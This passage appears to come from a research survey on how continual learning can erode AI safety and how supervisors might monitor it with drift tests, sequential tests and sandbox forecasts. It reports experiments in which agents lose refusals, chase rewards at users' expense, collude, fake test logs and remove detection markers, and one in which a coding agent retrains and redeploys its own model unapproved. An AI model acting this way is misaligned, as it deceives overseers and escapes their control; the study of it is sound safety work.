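The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view on whether agents will reflect on their goals at all. The objections are that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that developers may deliberately build agents that do not question their instructions. The essay answers that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worthwhile, so even an agent built purely for competence will have the habit of questioning goals. It concedes that it is less obvious whether the habit would extend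 to the agent's highest-level motives. Training might also instil good motives so firmly that no amount of reflection overturns them.

They do not regard every change of values as a failure. Some refinement may be necessary, because a system that never revised its concepts would keep its designers' mistakes. They also see possible benefits for supervisors. If learning is quick and lasting, people could correct a bad tendency soon after noticing it, although the authors are unsure whether methods that teach skills well will teach values equally well. An honest agent that remembers what it did could also explain its reasons better than one that has lost its earlier reasoning. The authors consider legible reasoning and memories most important for steering the process, because a monitor reading them could notice a worrying change of goals before the agent acts on it.

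## Experiments: what later learning does to a model's behaviour

Theorists can work out what an idealised agent would do after learning something new, but researchers have to run experiments to find out what a language model would do. They usually take a model that behaves acceptably, measure its behaviour, let it learn, and measure again. Many studies measure how often the model refuses harmful requests (its refusal rate) and how often such requests succeed (the attack success rate). These rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also attempt a harmful task and fail.

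A model may refuse less often after further training because it learned something bad, or because any further training might have had the same effect. To tell these apart, researchers need a second copy of the model that was trained for the same time on something else, but many of the comparisons below are only between a model before and after further training.

### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

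In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a language model's refusals even when the new training data were harmless. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code became misaligned in areas unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "propensity cross-contamination" for a change in one tendency that affects another, seemingly unrelated one. They mention a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model talk about goblins more often.

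Later studies have tried other narrow lessons. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* fine-tuned models to claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Control copies received a non-AGI version of the same training. In tests with Petri, an automated tool that puts models through simulated situations, the gap between the AGI-trained models and the controls was small and within the margin of error on both open-weight models, at +0.25 for Qwen3-30B and −0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

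The researchers found effects they call clear and concerning when the models acted as agents with tools and had a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. But in the blackmail scenario, the control copy of GPT-4.1 behaved much better than the model had before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the control training suppressed the behaviour, or that almost any fine-tuning would have shifted it. If they had compared the AGI copy only with the control, they would have attributed the whole difference to the AGI lesson.

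Developers can try to train emergent misalignment away, but *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up cited in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), reports that common remedies can leave the bad behaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a way to test how long a remedy lasts. The researchers deliberately make a model misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They suppress the misalignment, then retrain the model on the same examples for up to three passes, saving a copy at five points. They test each copy to see how much retraining it takes to bring the behaviour back.

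This is more informative than a single before-and-after comparison, and because all the copies come from one training run, differences between runs can't affect the result. The test is harsh, though, since it measures resistance to being taught the original fault again, while a system in ordinary use would mostly be learning other things.

### Models that set their own training tasks

In all of these experiments, people chose the examples. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that produce their own examples. It uses "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise while an agent is improving itself, with no attacker and no one deliberately feeding it unsafe data.

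Shao and colleagues tested self-training systems including Absolute-Zero, a language model that alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them and trains on the results, and AgentGen, which invents environments and planning tasks. They tested versions with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights, before and after self-training, on standard collections of harmful requests and risky tasks. Every model became less safe. They also ran Absolute-Zero's training themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-weight models, testing safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

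That last result resembles what Qi and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning. The loss may therefore come from further training itself and have little to do with the model choosing its own problems. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started as base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose than a commercial chatbot would.

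The third system, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen. It looks for where its recent attempts failed and sets itself harder tasks based on those failures. Before self-training, it refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided clicking on phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. For a supervisor, this is worse than a slightly lower score on a test of harmful questions, because the agent could now harm its own user while doing an innocent task.

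### Memories that change behaviour

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder, work through real software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies it learned. They then put these strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful software. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

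A supervisor who read a list of debugging strategies would have little reason to expect the agent's refusals to weaken. The experiment compares an agent with notes to one without, so it is hard to tell whether the advice itself weakened the refusals or whether the agent became more willing to write code because its context was full of coding material.

Another experiment used memories of what had pleased people. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of actions and feedback for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each with a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good feedback in the history, and the agent responded to a user who had been shot by offering comfort and suggesting deep breathing. The researchers tested seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose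 what had scored well before at the expense of the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Without memory, none of the models did so.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 60% estimates how models respond to a misleading record, not how often real work would produce one. A further experiment is relevant to that question. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

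The insurer's assistant could learn the same lesson from one delighted claimant. The abruptness matters for supervision because someone watching for a gradual decline would have seen nothing in the first 50 rounds. But the experiment used only one simulated customer-service history, with ten test questions at each point, so the timing of the collapse is weak evidence about other agents.

### Learning from rewards and from other agents

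*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studies a related kind of learning. The agent's weights stay fixed after an initial round of training, but each prompt includes a record of its past decisions and the rewards they earned.

In the main test of a single agent, the agent solves mathematics problems either by reasoning directly, which deducts 0.2 units from its score, or by using a coding tool, which deducts 0.7. A correct answer earns 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a complex one. If the agent can solve a simple problem either way, it nets 1.0 by reasoning directly and 0.5 with the tool. On a complex problem, the tool gives a higher expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points, because the extra 0.5 deducted is a tenth of the 5 units earned.

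The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to favour the tool. They trained one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for using the tool. In each of five rounds, they gave the agents simple problems and then tested them on complex ones.

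| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no added training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The two trained copies started with the best accuracy and ended slightly below the untrained one. Han and colleagues conclude that strong alignment training can make the later collapse worse. The fall in tool use is clear, but the evidence for this conclusion about accuracy is weaker. The DPO copy finished only 1.3 points behind the untrained model, and its accuracy had moved by almost nine points between the second and third rounds. The "tipping point" in the paper's title is also hard to find in these figures. Han and colleagues place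 the sharpest drop in tool use between the second and third rounds, but in all three Qwen models it came earlier, and the rest of the decline looks more gradual.

Giving up a calculator is also a rather mild failure. A second experiment, with eight agents that could see one another's choices, comes closer to misconduct. In each round, every agent decides whether to collude. If enough agents collude, each colluder's capital grows by 20%. If too few do, each colluder loses 20%. Agents that stay out keep what they have. An agent can therefore expect to gain from colluding for one round if it thinks the chance of success is better than even.

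When success required four colluders, ordinary Qwen3-8B agents colluded 76.8% of the time at first. DPO training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% and GRPO to 35.7%, but the rates rose again over the three rounds. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round and benefited, seven colluded in the second, and all eight in the third. The reasoning of two initially cautious agents shows that they looked at the previous result and expected the others to repeat it.

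When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round. The agents were learning from experience in both cases, but the cases differed in whether breaking the rule benefited them.

### Tools, workflows and the agent's own code

Agents can also write small programs and save them for later use. Shao and colleagues gave eight leading models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, and the second was similar but raised a security problem. On average, 65.5% of the attempts at the second task were unsafe. In some cases the tool was flawed, and in others a sound tool lacked a check that the new situation required. One agent built a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical data, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify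 patients. The 65.5% figure is a rate of unsafe results, not a decline from a safer starting point, but the results show how harmless learning can do damage when the agent applies it elsewhere.

A workflow is the sequence of steps a system follows to complete a task. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to rearrange a coding system's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its scores on programming exercises. The winning design had the model write three answers independently and then pick the best. The refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though the design looks harmless. The researchers traced part of this to the final step, which favoured detailed answers. When one answer only imitated a malicious program and another contained a working one, the system picked the working one. The underlying model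 did not change, so tests of the model alone would have missed the change in the system's behaviour.

Some systems go further and rewrite the code that runs them. According to tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), one of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, faked logs of tests it had not run and removed markers its designers had added to detect made-up output. The article attributes this to the pursuit of a high score by the shortest route, and concludes that people can safely let a system improve itself only as far as they can measure the results objectively. That was difficult in this case because the system could edit the code that measured its results.

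Some models fail at self-improvement. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports preliminary experiments with three open-weight models, including the large DeepSeek V4 Pro, in Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that works by revising an agent's instructions. All three models produced only empty or broken changes. This result applies to particular models in one framework, and a more capable model may not have the same limit.

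### The coding agent that retrained its own model

In the experiments so far, researchers had set up the process by which the system learned. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an agent that started a training run on its own initiative.

Irregular used one open-weights model, meaning one whose weights an organisation can download and run on its own computers. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded their weights from the same saved file. This arrangement appeals to companies that run their own AI because one capable model can fill several roles.

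The application was supposed to translate plain English into commands in "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a user might ask for a new column with 1.09 subtracted from every rating. The application initially scored 0% on test requests that Irregular had kept back. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code and testing tools, the model's weights, training software and the means to deploy a new model.

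It identified the shared model as the cause and fine-tuned it, rather than trying to fix the problem in the surrounding software. It then installed the new version, which powered the application and every future instance of the coding agent.

Irregular varied the conditions to see what made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning. Agents proposed it more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. The model's ability also mattered a great deal. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

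Irregular also showed that a model updated like this could absorb sensitive information during training and reproduce it after losing access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that ran on the shared weights.

The agent need not have wanted to change itself. Fine-tuning is a standard way to improve a model, and the agent had been told what result to achieve but not how. Irregular is concerned that training and deploying a model can each be legitimate engineering work, yet together produce a lasting change that nobody separately approved. A manager who checked whether the application now handled kelp correctly would see a successful repair, and would discover the lost refusal only by testing for it.

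The experiment gave the agent every permission it needed, on a problem that the original model could not solve, so we cannot use it to estimate how often agents do this in ordinary companies. But it weakens the distinction between a system that learns and one that its developer replaces, because a new version with new weights went into service, as in any release, after the system in use had decided to make it. Irregular recommends that organisations decide in advance whether an agent may modify a model, and have a separate process for evaluating and approving any resulting model.

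### When safe behaviour lasted or came back

In some experiments, the effects of alignment training lasted. Han and colleagues ran a bargaining game in which eight agents negotiated over a number for six rounds. Some agents had to push the number up and the others had to push it down. An agent broke its role if it proposed a change in the wrong direction or no change. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on 24 scenarios and tested it on 87 others. The trained model's violations stayed low throughout, while those of the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini increased as the rounds went on. The GPT models tended to keep to their roles until about the third round.

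The base model and training method were the same as for one of the copies that gave up its tools. The outcomes may have differed because the mathematics test steadily rewarded leaving the tool alone, while the bargaining game gave more mixed signals. If so, supervisors who want to know whether a system will stay aligned should look closely at what its work rewards.

Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage they had found. They gave the self-trained model a short round of safety training and changed the instructions for the others, for instance by telling an agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions.

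| What had changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion) | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (coding strategies) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (past feedback) | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow (best of three answers) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In each of the bottom three rows, the new instruction recovered roughly a quarter of what the system had lost. That is a good result for a sentence or two of text, but about three quarters of the loss remained, so supervisors could not consider the problem solved.

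One advantage of instructions is that people can restore them exactly. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) uses this in its design. A coding agent improves a program over many sessions, each starting from the code saved in the last. The researchers reload the agent's instructions every session, including a short statement of values, so the code accumulates changes while the statement stays the same. As the title indicates, the choice of values affects what the agent builds.

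Replay, which mixes old safety examples into the new training, gives the most complete recovery. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several finished models on 60,000 further examples of educational material about chemistry. Direct requests for harmful content succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and between 20% and 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 examples from the original safety training, less than 5% of the total, the rate stayed at about 2% for every model.

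The paper's main idea is to teach a model its values from the very start of training ("token zero"), whereas most developers wait until near the end. After the chemistry lessons, models with this early training still did best on tests of values, even without the replay, although their scores fell too. The early training gave them no clear protection against harmful requests, and that protection required the replay. A developer who tested only the models' values would therefore have been too optimistic.

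Replay worked much better here than the added safety training did for Absolute-Zero. This may be partly because replay was applied during the learning rather than after it, but the models and tests also differed.

A developer could also repeat such training on a schedule. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might require this for systems whose weights change in use, and refers to a protocol by Jackson and colleagues (2026) in which a model gets a small amount of character training every day before it goes back into service. The chemistry experiment is somewhat encouraging because a small set of the right examples was enough. But it covered only one course of further training, and a daily routine would have to work hundreds of times in a row.

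*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, writes the aim of such repeated training as a quantity to minimise:

L = L_pref + λR − γM

L_pref measures how badly the model meets people's current preferences. R measures how far the model has moved from earlier versions whose behaviour people had accepted, and λ is the weight on R. M is an optional term, weighted by γ, for drawing on records of past preferences. According to the survey, the target changes because regulations and social norms change and people discover new faults. A large λ preserves old behaviour and makes it harder to correct.

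The result also depends on which earlier version serves as the anchor. Suppose the insurer's assistant marks a test claim for payment 90% of the time at release, and recent feedback pulls towards 50%. In the simplest version of the formula, with squared distances, λ = 1 and no M, each update lands halfway between the anchor and the feedback. If the anchor is always the release version, the rate falls to 70% and stays there. If the anchor is yesterday's version, the rate falls to 70%, then 60%, then 55%, and ends up at 50%, as it would with no anchor, even though each daily change is smaller than the last. Replaying the original safety examples works more like the fixed anchor.

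All of this assumes that a developer controls the training. Shao and colleagues point out that a self-evolving agent often picks its own data, so nobody can add safety examples. An agent that learns by writing notes has no training run to add safety examples to.

### Short runs as a stand-in for months of use

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the fine-tuning results as analogues of what continual learning might do, and argue that slow, cumulative learning gives failures more chances to appear. The experiments with memory and rewards are closer to continual learning, but they are short. Han and colleagues' agents learned for three to six rounds, and the longest run by Shao and colleagues lasted 100, whereas a claims assistant might handle 100 cases in a morning.

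Real work also teaches a model different things than these experiments do. During ordinary training, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares deployment to a further phase of training in which the objective is to do well at whatever job the system has, and nobody has chosen the data with alignment in mind. The essay compares this to people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about their hours. It mentions one existing experiment that somewhat resembles this kind of training, in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

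Researchers cannot easily correct for this, because the bias could run either way. They often choose conditions in which they expect trouble, such as a history in which refunds earn praise, so their results may overstate the trouble in an average workplace. Failed collusion pushed agents back towards the rules, so more experience can also improve behaviour. But a short test can miss a failure completely. If Shao and colleagues had stopped their customer-service experiment after 50 rounds, they would have reported stable behaviour.

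## Monitoring from outside: drift tests, repeated evaluation and forecasts

Experiments on learning systems usually stop after a few rounds, but the supervisors of a deployed system can keep measuring it for as long as it runs. The simplest tools need only the system's inputs and outputs, so even a company that rents its AI model and has no access to the weights can use them. Statisticians developed many of these tools for simpler software, such as credit scoring, in which the model stays fixed while conditions change.

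### Drift in the data

Let x be an insurance claim and y the right decision on it. In covariate drift, the mix of claims, P(x), changes, but the right decision for any given claim, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hard winter might triple the number of claims for burst pipes. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. If fraudsters start using AI to produce convincing plumbers' invoices, a claim that deserved payment last year may deserve an investigation now, even though it looks the same. Supervisors can spot covariate drift as soon as the claims arrive. Concept drift takes longer to detect because someone first has to establish the right decisions, and a fraud investigation can take months.

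A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two batches of data would be if both came from the same source. For a single quantity, such as the size of a claim, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every amount, it compares the share of claims at or below that amount in each batch, and it takes the largest gap, D. With n claims in one batch and m in the other, chance alone produces a gap this large only about 5% of the time:

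D > 1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m))

With 500 claims from June and 500 from December, the threshold is 0.086. If 60% of the June claims but only 50% of the December claims are for €2,000 or less, the gap of 0.10 counts as a change. With 50,000 claims in each batch, the threshold falls to 0.0086, so a gap of 0.01 counts. A large insurer will find a "significant" change almost every time it runs the test, and still has to decide which changes matter.

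Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to measure the size of a shift. They sort the data into categories and compare each category's expected share, e, with its actual share, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

The same formula works for a system's outputs. Suppose the claims assistant's decisions have changed as follows since its release.

| Decision | Share at release (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) · ln(a / e) |
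|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Ask for more documents | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Pass to an investigator | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |

The total is about 0.14. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a minor shift, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate, and more than 0.25 is large. The index is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, and de Blanc used the same divergence to compare an agent's old and new models. The rule of thumb ignores sample size. With ten categories and 100 claims in each batch, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18, which counts as a moderate shift under the rule.

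For both methods, someone has to choose which periods to compare. ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing"), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, makes that choice itself as the data arrive. It keeps a window of recent results, each between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a claim the assistant paid and 0 for any other decision. As results come in, it tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

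ε = √( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n / f) )

it reports a change and drops the older part. Here n is the total number of results and f is the accepted risk of a false alarm at each step. Suppose the assistant pays half of its first 5,000 claims, and the rate then drops suddenly to 35%. With f at 5%, ADWIN would typically notice after about 300 further claims. A drop of only five percentage points would take it more than 5,000.

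### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm, on average, in one of every 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. An insurer that runs this test nightly on fresh data has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 nights (1 − 0.95³⁰) and should expect about 18 in a year. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously. Dividing the 5% by 365 would keep the yearly risk of a false alarm low, but the test would then miss smaller changes, and the insurer would have to know in advance how many tests it would run.

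Sequential tests let people check the results as often as they like. One way to build them is to treat the test as a bet. Suppose that at release the assistant marked the insurer's test claim, the €2,400 bill for water damage, for payment 90% of the time. The insurer wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 70%. It starts with an imaginary stake of €1 and multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, each time the assistant marks the claim for payment, and by 0.3/0.1, or 3, each time it doesn't.

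If the rate is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair. Under Ville's inequality, a fair bet has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The insurer can therefore check after every run and raise the alarm at €20, and its total risk of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the test continues. If the rate has fallen to 70%, the stake reaches €20 after a little over 20 runs on average.

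This guarantee makes late changes harder to detect. The stake usually shrinks while the assistant stays the same, and after 100 runs without a change it is typically worth about a thousandth of a cent. If the assistant changes at that point, the stake needs nearly 100 more runs to reach €20. The insurer could instead divide its €1 into twelve parts, start a new bet with one part each month, and raise the alarm when the total reaches €20. A change at the start of a month would then take around 40 runs to detect, and the false-alarm guarantee would still hold.

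Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply a sequential test to language models that someone may have altered after their first evaluation. In their experiments, the test detected changes in toxicity and translation performance using hundreds of prompts. They also added a setting for how much change to tolerate. A system that learns needs this setting because it is supposed to change, and a test that reacted to every difference would raise an alarm almost immediately.

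### Rerunning a fixed set of questions

The PSI of 0.14 does not show whether the assistant has become stricter or the claims have become worse. To find out, the insurer can save a set of claims and give them to the assistant again later. Because the claims are the same, any consistent difference in the results must come from the assistant.

If the insurer also kept a complete copy of the assistant as released, including its memory and settings, it can run both versions on both sets of claims and compare how many each one pays.

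| Share of claims paid | Spring claims | Winter claims |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant as released | 50% | 38% |
| Assistant today | 44% | 35% |

The payment rate in actual use fell from 50% to 35%. On the spring claims, today's assistant has a payment rate six percentage points lower than the released version's, and the other nine points of the fall come from the change in the claims. On the winter claims, the two versions differ by only three points. The assistant has therefore changed most on the kinds of claim that are common in spring, so the insurer knows where to look. Without the saved copy, the insurer would have only the spring comparison. A company that rents its model may lose access to the old version if the provider retires it.

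The system must not learn from the rerun. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that a model may overfit to repeated tests, especially if it learns from implicit feedback, such as whether a user seems satisfied. Similarly, Fazl Barez writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article that a model could learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. The insurer can avoid this by testing a copy of the assistant's current state with learning switched off, then deleting the copy.

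Fixed questions also go out of date. If a new law obliges insurers to pay for a type of damage they used to exclude, some answers that were right become wrong. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system gives the same answer when its input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic law in the same way by day and by night, even after the law changes. The insurer could change the claimant's name or reorder the sentences in a claim and check that the decision stays the same. This doesn't test whether the decision is right, so an assistant that refused every claim would pass.

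A test set can also leave out the situation in which a change would appear. Barez imagines users who object when a coding assistant refuses a request, often by explaining that they are security professionals. Many of them are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and it starts to comply when they do. The assistant might still refuse every request in a test set of single messages, and the change would appear only if the set included a follow-up message objecting to the refusal.

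The number of test runs grows with the number of versions. If each of the insurer's 500 employees has an assistant with its own memory, testing every assistant on 300 claims takes 150,000 runs a night. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* considers a future in which half the world's adults have a personal assistant that learns continually, and lists cheap, fast evaluations that people can repeat often as an open problem.

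### Sandboxes and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that evaluators would ideally test a learning system after every learning step, but consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and to individual users. They propose studying many possible learning trajectories before release and then forecasting how each deployed copy will change.

For the first part, evaluators would build a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a controlled environment in which copies of a system work and learn over many sessions. They could write the inputs themselves to test particular conditions and stage attacks. They could also simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next task if it would do so in real use. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause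 learning and measure the system's behavioural profile.

The insurer might run 200 copies of its assistant through a simulated year of claims, with some claimants who exaggerate and some handlers who are always in a hurry. If it gave every copy a set of test claims at the end of each simulated week, it would have 52 weekly results for each copy. It could use these to estimate how often ordinary work makes the assistant too strict or too lenient, and how much effort an attacker would need to cause the same change.

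The trajectories would also serve as training data for a predictive monitor. Each training example combines the system's state at one time, the inputs it received next, and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor learns to predict the profile from the state and the inputs. This is ordinary supervised learning and does not require anyone to understand the system's internal workings. If supervisors cannot see the state, they could try giving the monitor the record of the system's inputs and outputs since release, though its information would then be incomplete.

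To forecast many sessions ahead, a monitor must also predict how claimants will respond to the changed assistant. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want monitors to state how uncertain they are and to warn when a trajectory is becoming less predictable or looks like the work of an attacker. In one of their examples, an attacker makes a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring that gradually change what the system will explain.

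These monitors differ from the filters that companies already use, which examine single inputs, outputs or passages of reasoning. Developers calibrate those filters on the released version of the system. After the system has been learning for months, a filter may flag situations it now handles correctly and miss faults that did not exist at release.

### A forecast for learning in context

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one existing example of predictive monitoring, which covers only learning within a single context. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave small language models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured the probability that each model would answer the next question as that persona would.

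They treat the model as if it were weighing evidence for and against the persona. The log-odds in favour (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against) start at a low value b and rise with the number of examples, N:

log-odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each additional example count for less than the one before. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, at

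N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the made-up values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, N* is 16, and the model changes as follows.

| Examples in the context | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer that fits the persona | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The evidence accumulates smoothly, but the behaviour changes slowly at first, then fast, and then hardly at all. This may be why a system can look stable for a long time before it shifts. The customer-service agent of Shao and colleagues followed this pattern, shifting at around round 60, but nobody has fitted the formula to that agent.

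Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the models towards or away from each persona by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, a technique called activation steering. This adds a constant to the formula that depends on the strength of the push. They fitted the formula to their results at some strengths and predicted the results at others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas, and the correlation for the crossover point N* was 0.97.

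These are excellent results, but supervisors need to predict the later part of a learning curve from its start, and the researchers instead tested predictions for steering strengths they had held back. Someone who had seen only the first four examples in the table would have to estimate b, γ and α from a nearly flat stretch of the curve, where many combinations fit about equally well. The study also used models with 7 to 9 billion weights and mainly tested two-sided concepts, using examples that all pointed the same way, whereas an assistant at work receives mixed evidence on many matters at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues present no comparable monitor for systems that store memories or change their weights.

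### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A monitor trained in a sandbox works only if similar starting points and similar inputs lead to similar results. Many physical systems do not behave like this. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart at an exponential rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If the states start a distance δ apart, the distance after t sessions is roughly δ · e^(λt), as long as it remains small. Suppose supervisors can measure the starting state to within δ and can accept a forecast error of up to Δ. Their forecasts are then useful for

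t = ln(Δ / δ) / λ

sessions. With λ = 0.1 per session, δ = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, this gives ln(100) / 0.1, or about 46 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely gives ln(1,000) / 0.1, or about 69, so it adds only 23.

Those 23 sessions would require a hundred times as many test runs. If the state were a single payment rate of about 90%, the insurer would need some 90,000 runs to measure it with a standard error of 0.001, and 9 million to reduce the error to 0.0001. Slowing the divergence helps much more, since halving λ doubles the horizon to 92 sessions. Weather forecasters face the same limit. They have a good understanding of the equations that govern the atmosphere, but small details they cannot measure eventually ruin any long-range forecast.

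The value of λ here is invented. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe chaos in learning AI systems as plausible, not established. They point out that networks combine the tokens in a context through complicated non-linear operations, that systems manage stored memories in a similarly complicated way, and that the mathematical landscape in which weights change has features associated with chaos. Randomness in a system's outputs does not remove the problem, because random systems can also amplify small differences. Users' reactions might reduce or increase these differences.

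Evaluators could test for chaos by running two copies of the claims assistant that differ in one stored note, giving both the same claims, and measuring the gap between their profiles each week. Exponential growth of the gap in one pair would demonstrate chaos, but the test could not rule it out even if a thousand pairs stayed close, since the system might be sensitive only in states that never arose in the sandbox.

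Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Climate scientists, for example, can describe a typical January decades ahead, even though they can't predict the weather on any one day. Similarly, the insurer might be able to forecast that about 2% of its assistants will become too strict within a year, without knowing which ones. This would help it decide how many reviewers to hire, but not which assistants they should check.

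### Outcomes that a sandbox misses

A system can be perfectly predictable from any given starting point and still surprise its evaluators. An attractor is a region of states that a system moves towards and then tends to stay in, and the starting points that lead there form its basin. Hopfield networks, an early type of neural network, store several patterns as attractors. Given a damaged version of one pattern, the network settles on the complete version, but this output gives evaluators no information about the other stored patterns.

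An assistant with stored memory could have two attractors, or self-reinforcing habits, for handling late invoices. If it has a few notes about suspicious ones, it may retrieve them whenever a late invoice arrives, check the claim more closely, find a small irregularity and write another note. If most of its notes describe honest plumbers who are behind with their paperwork, it may pay without looking closely and find nothing to record. Evaluators who started every sandbox run with an empty memory and a typical mix of claims might see only the second habit.

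Safe runs provide only limited evidence. If the insurer's evaluators see no bad outcome in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the standard 95% confidence limit. At that rate, 10,000 deployed copies would produce about 100 bad outcomes. This estimate assumes that the sandbox reproduces real use. An attacker would choose inputs that ordinary use never produces, and the resulting change could outlast the attack, because a system that has moved into another basin tends to stay there after the inputs return to normal.

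As with chaos, one trajectory can prove that another attractor exists, but proving that there are no others requires knowledge of every possible state. A system can have either problem without the other. Edward Lorenz's model of air currents is chaotic with a single attractor, while a Hopfield network can have many attractors without chaos.

### Systems that are easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start building sandboxes and monitors for today's systems to find out how common these problems are. They want developers to use the results to design systems that avoid them.

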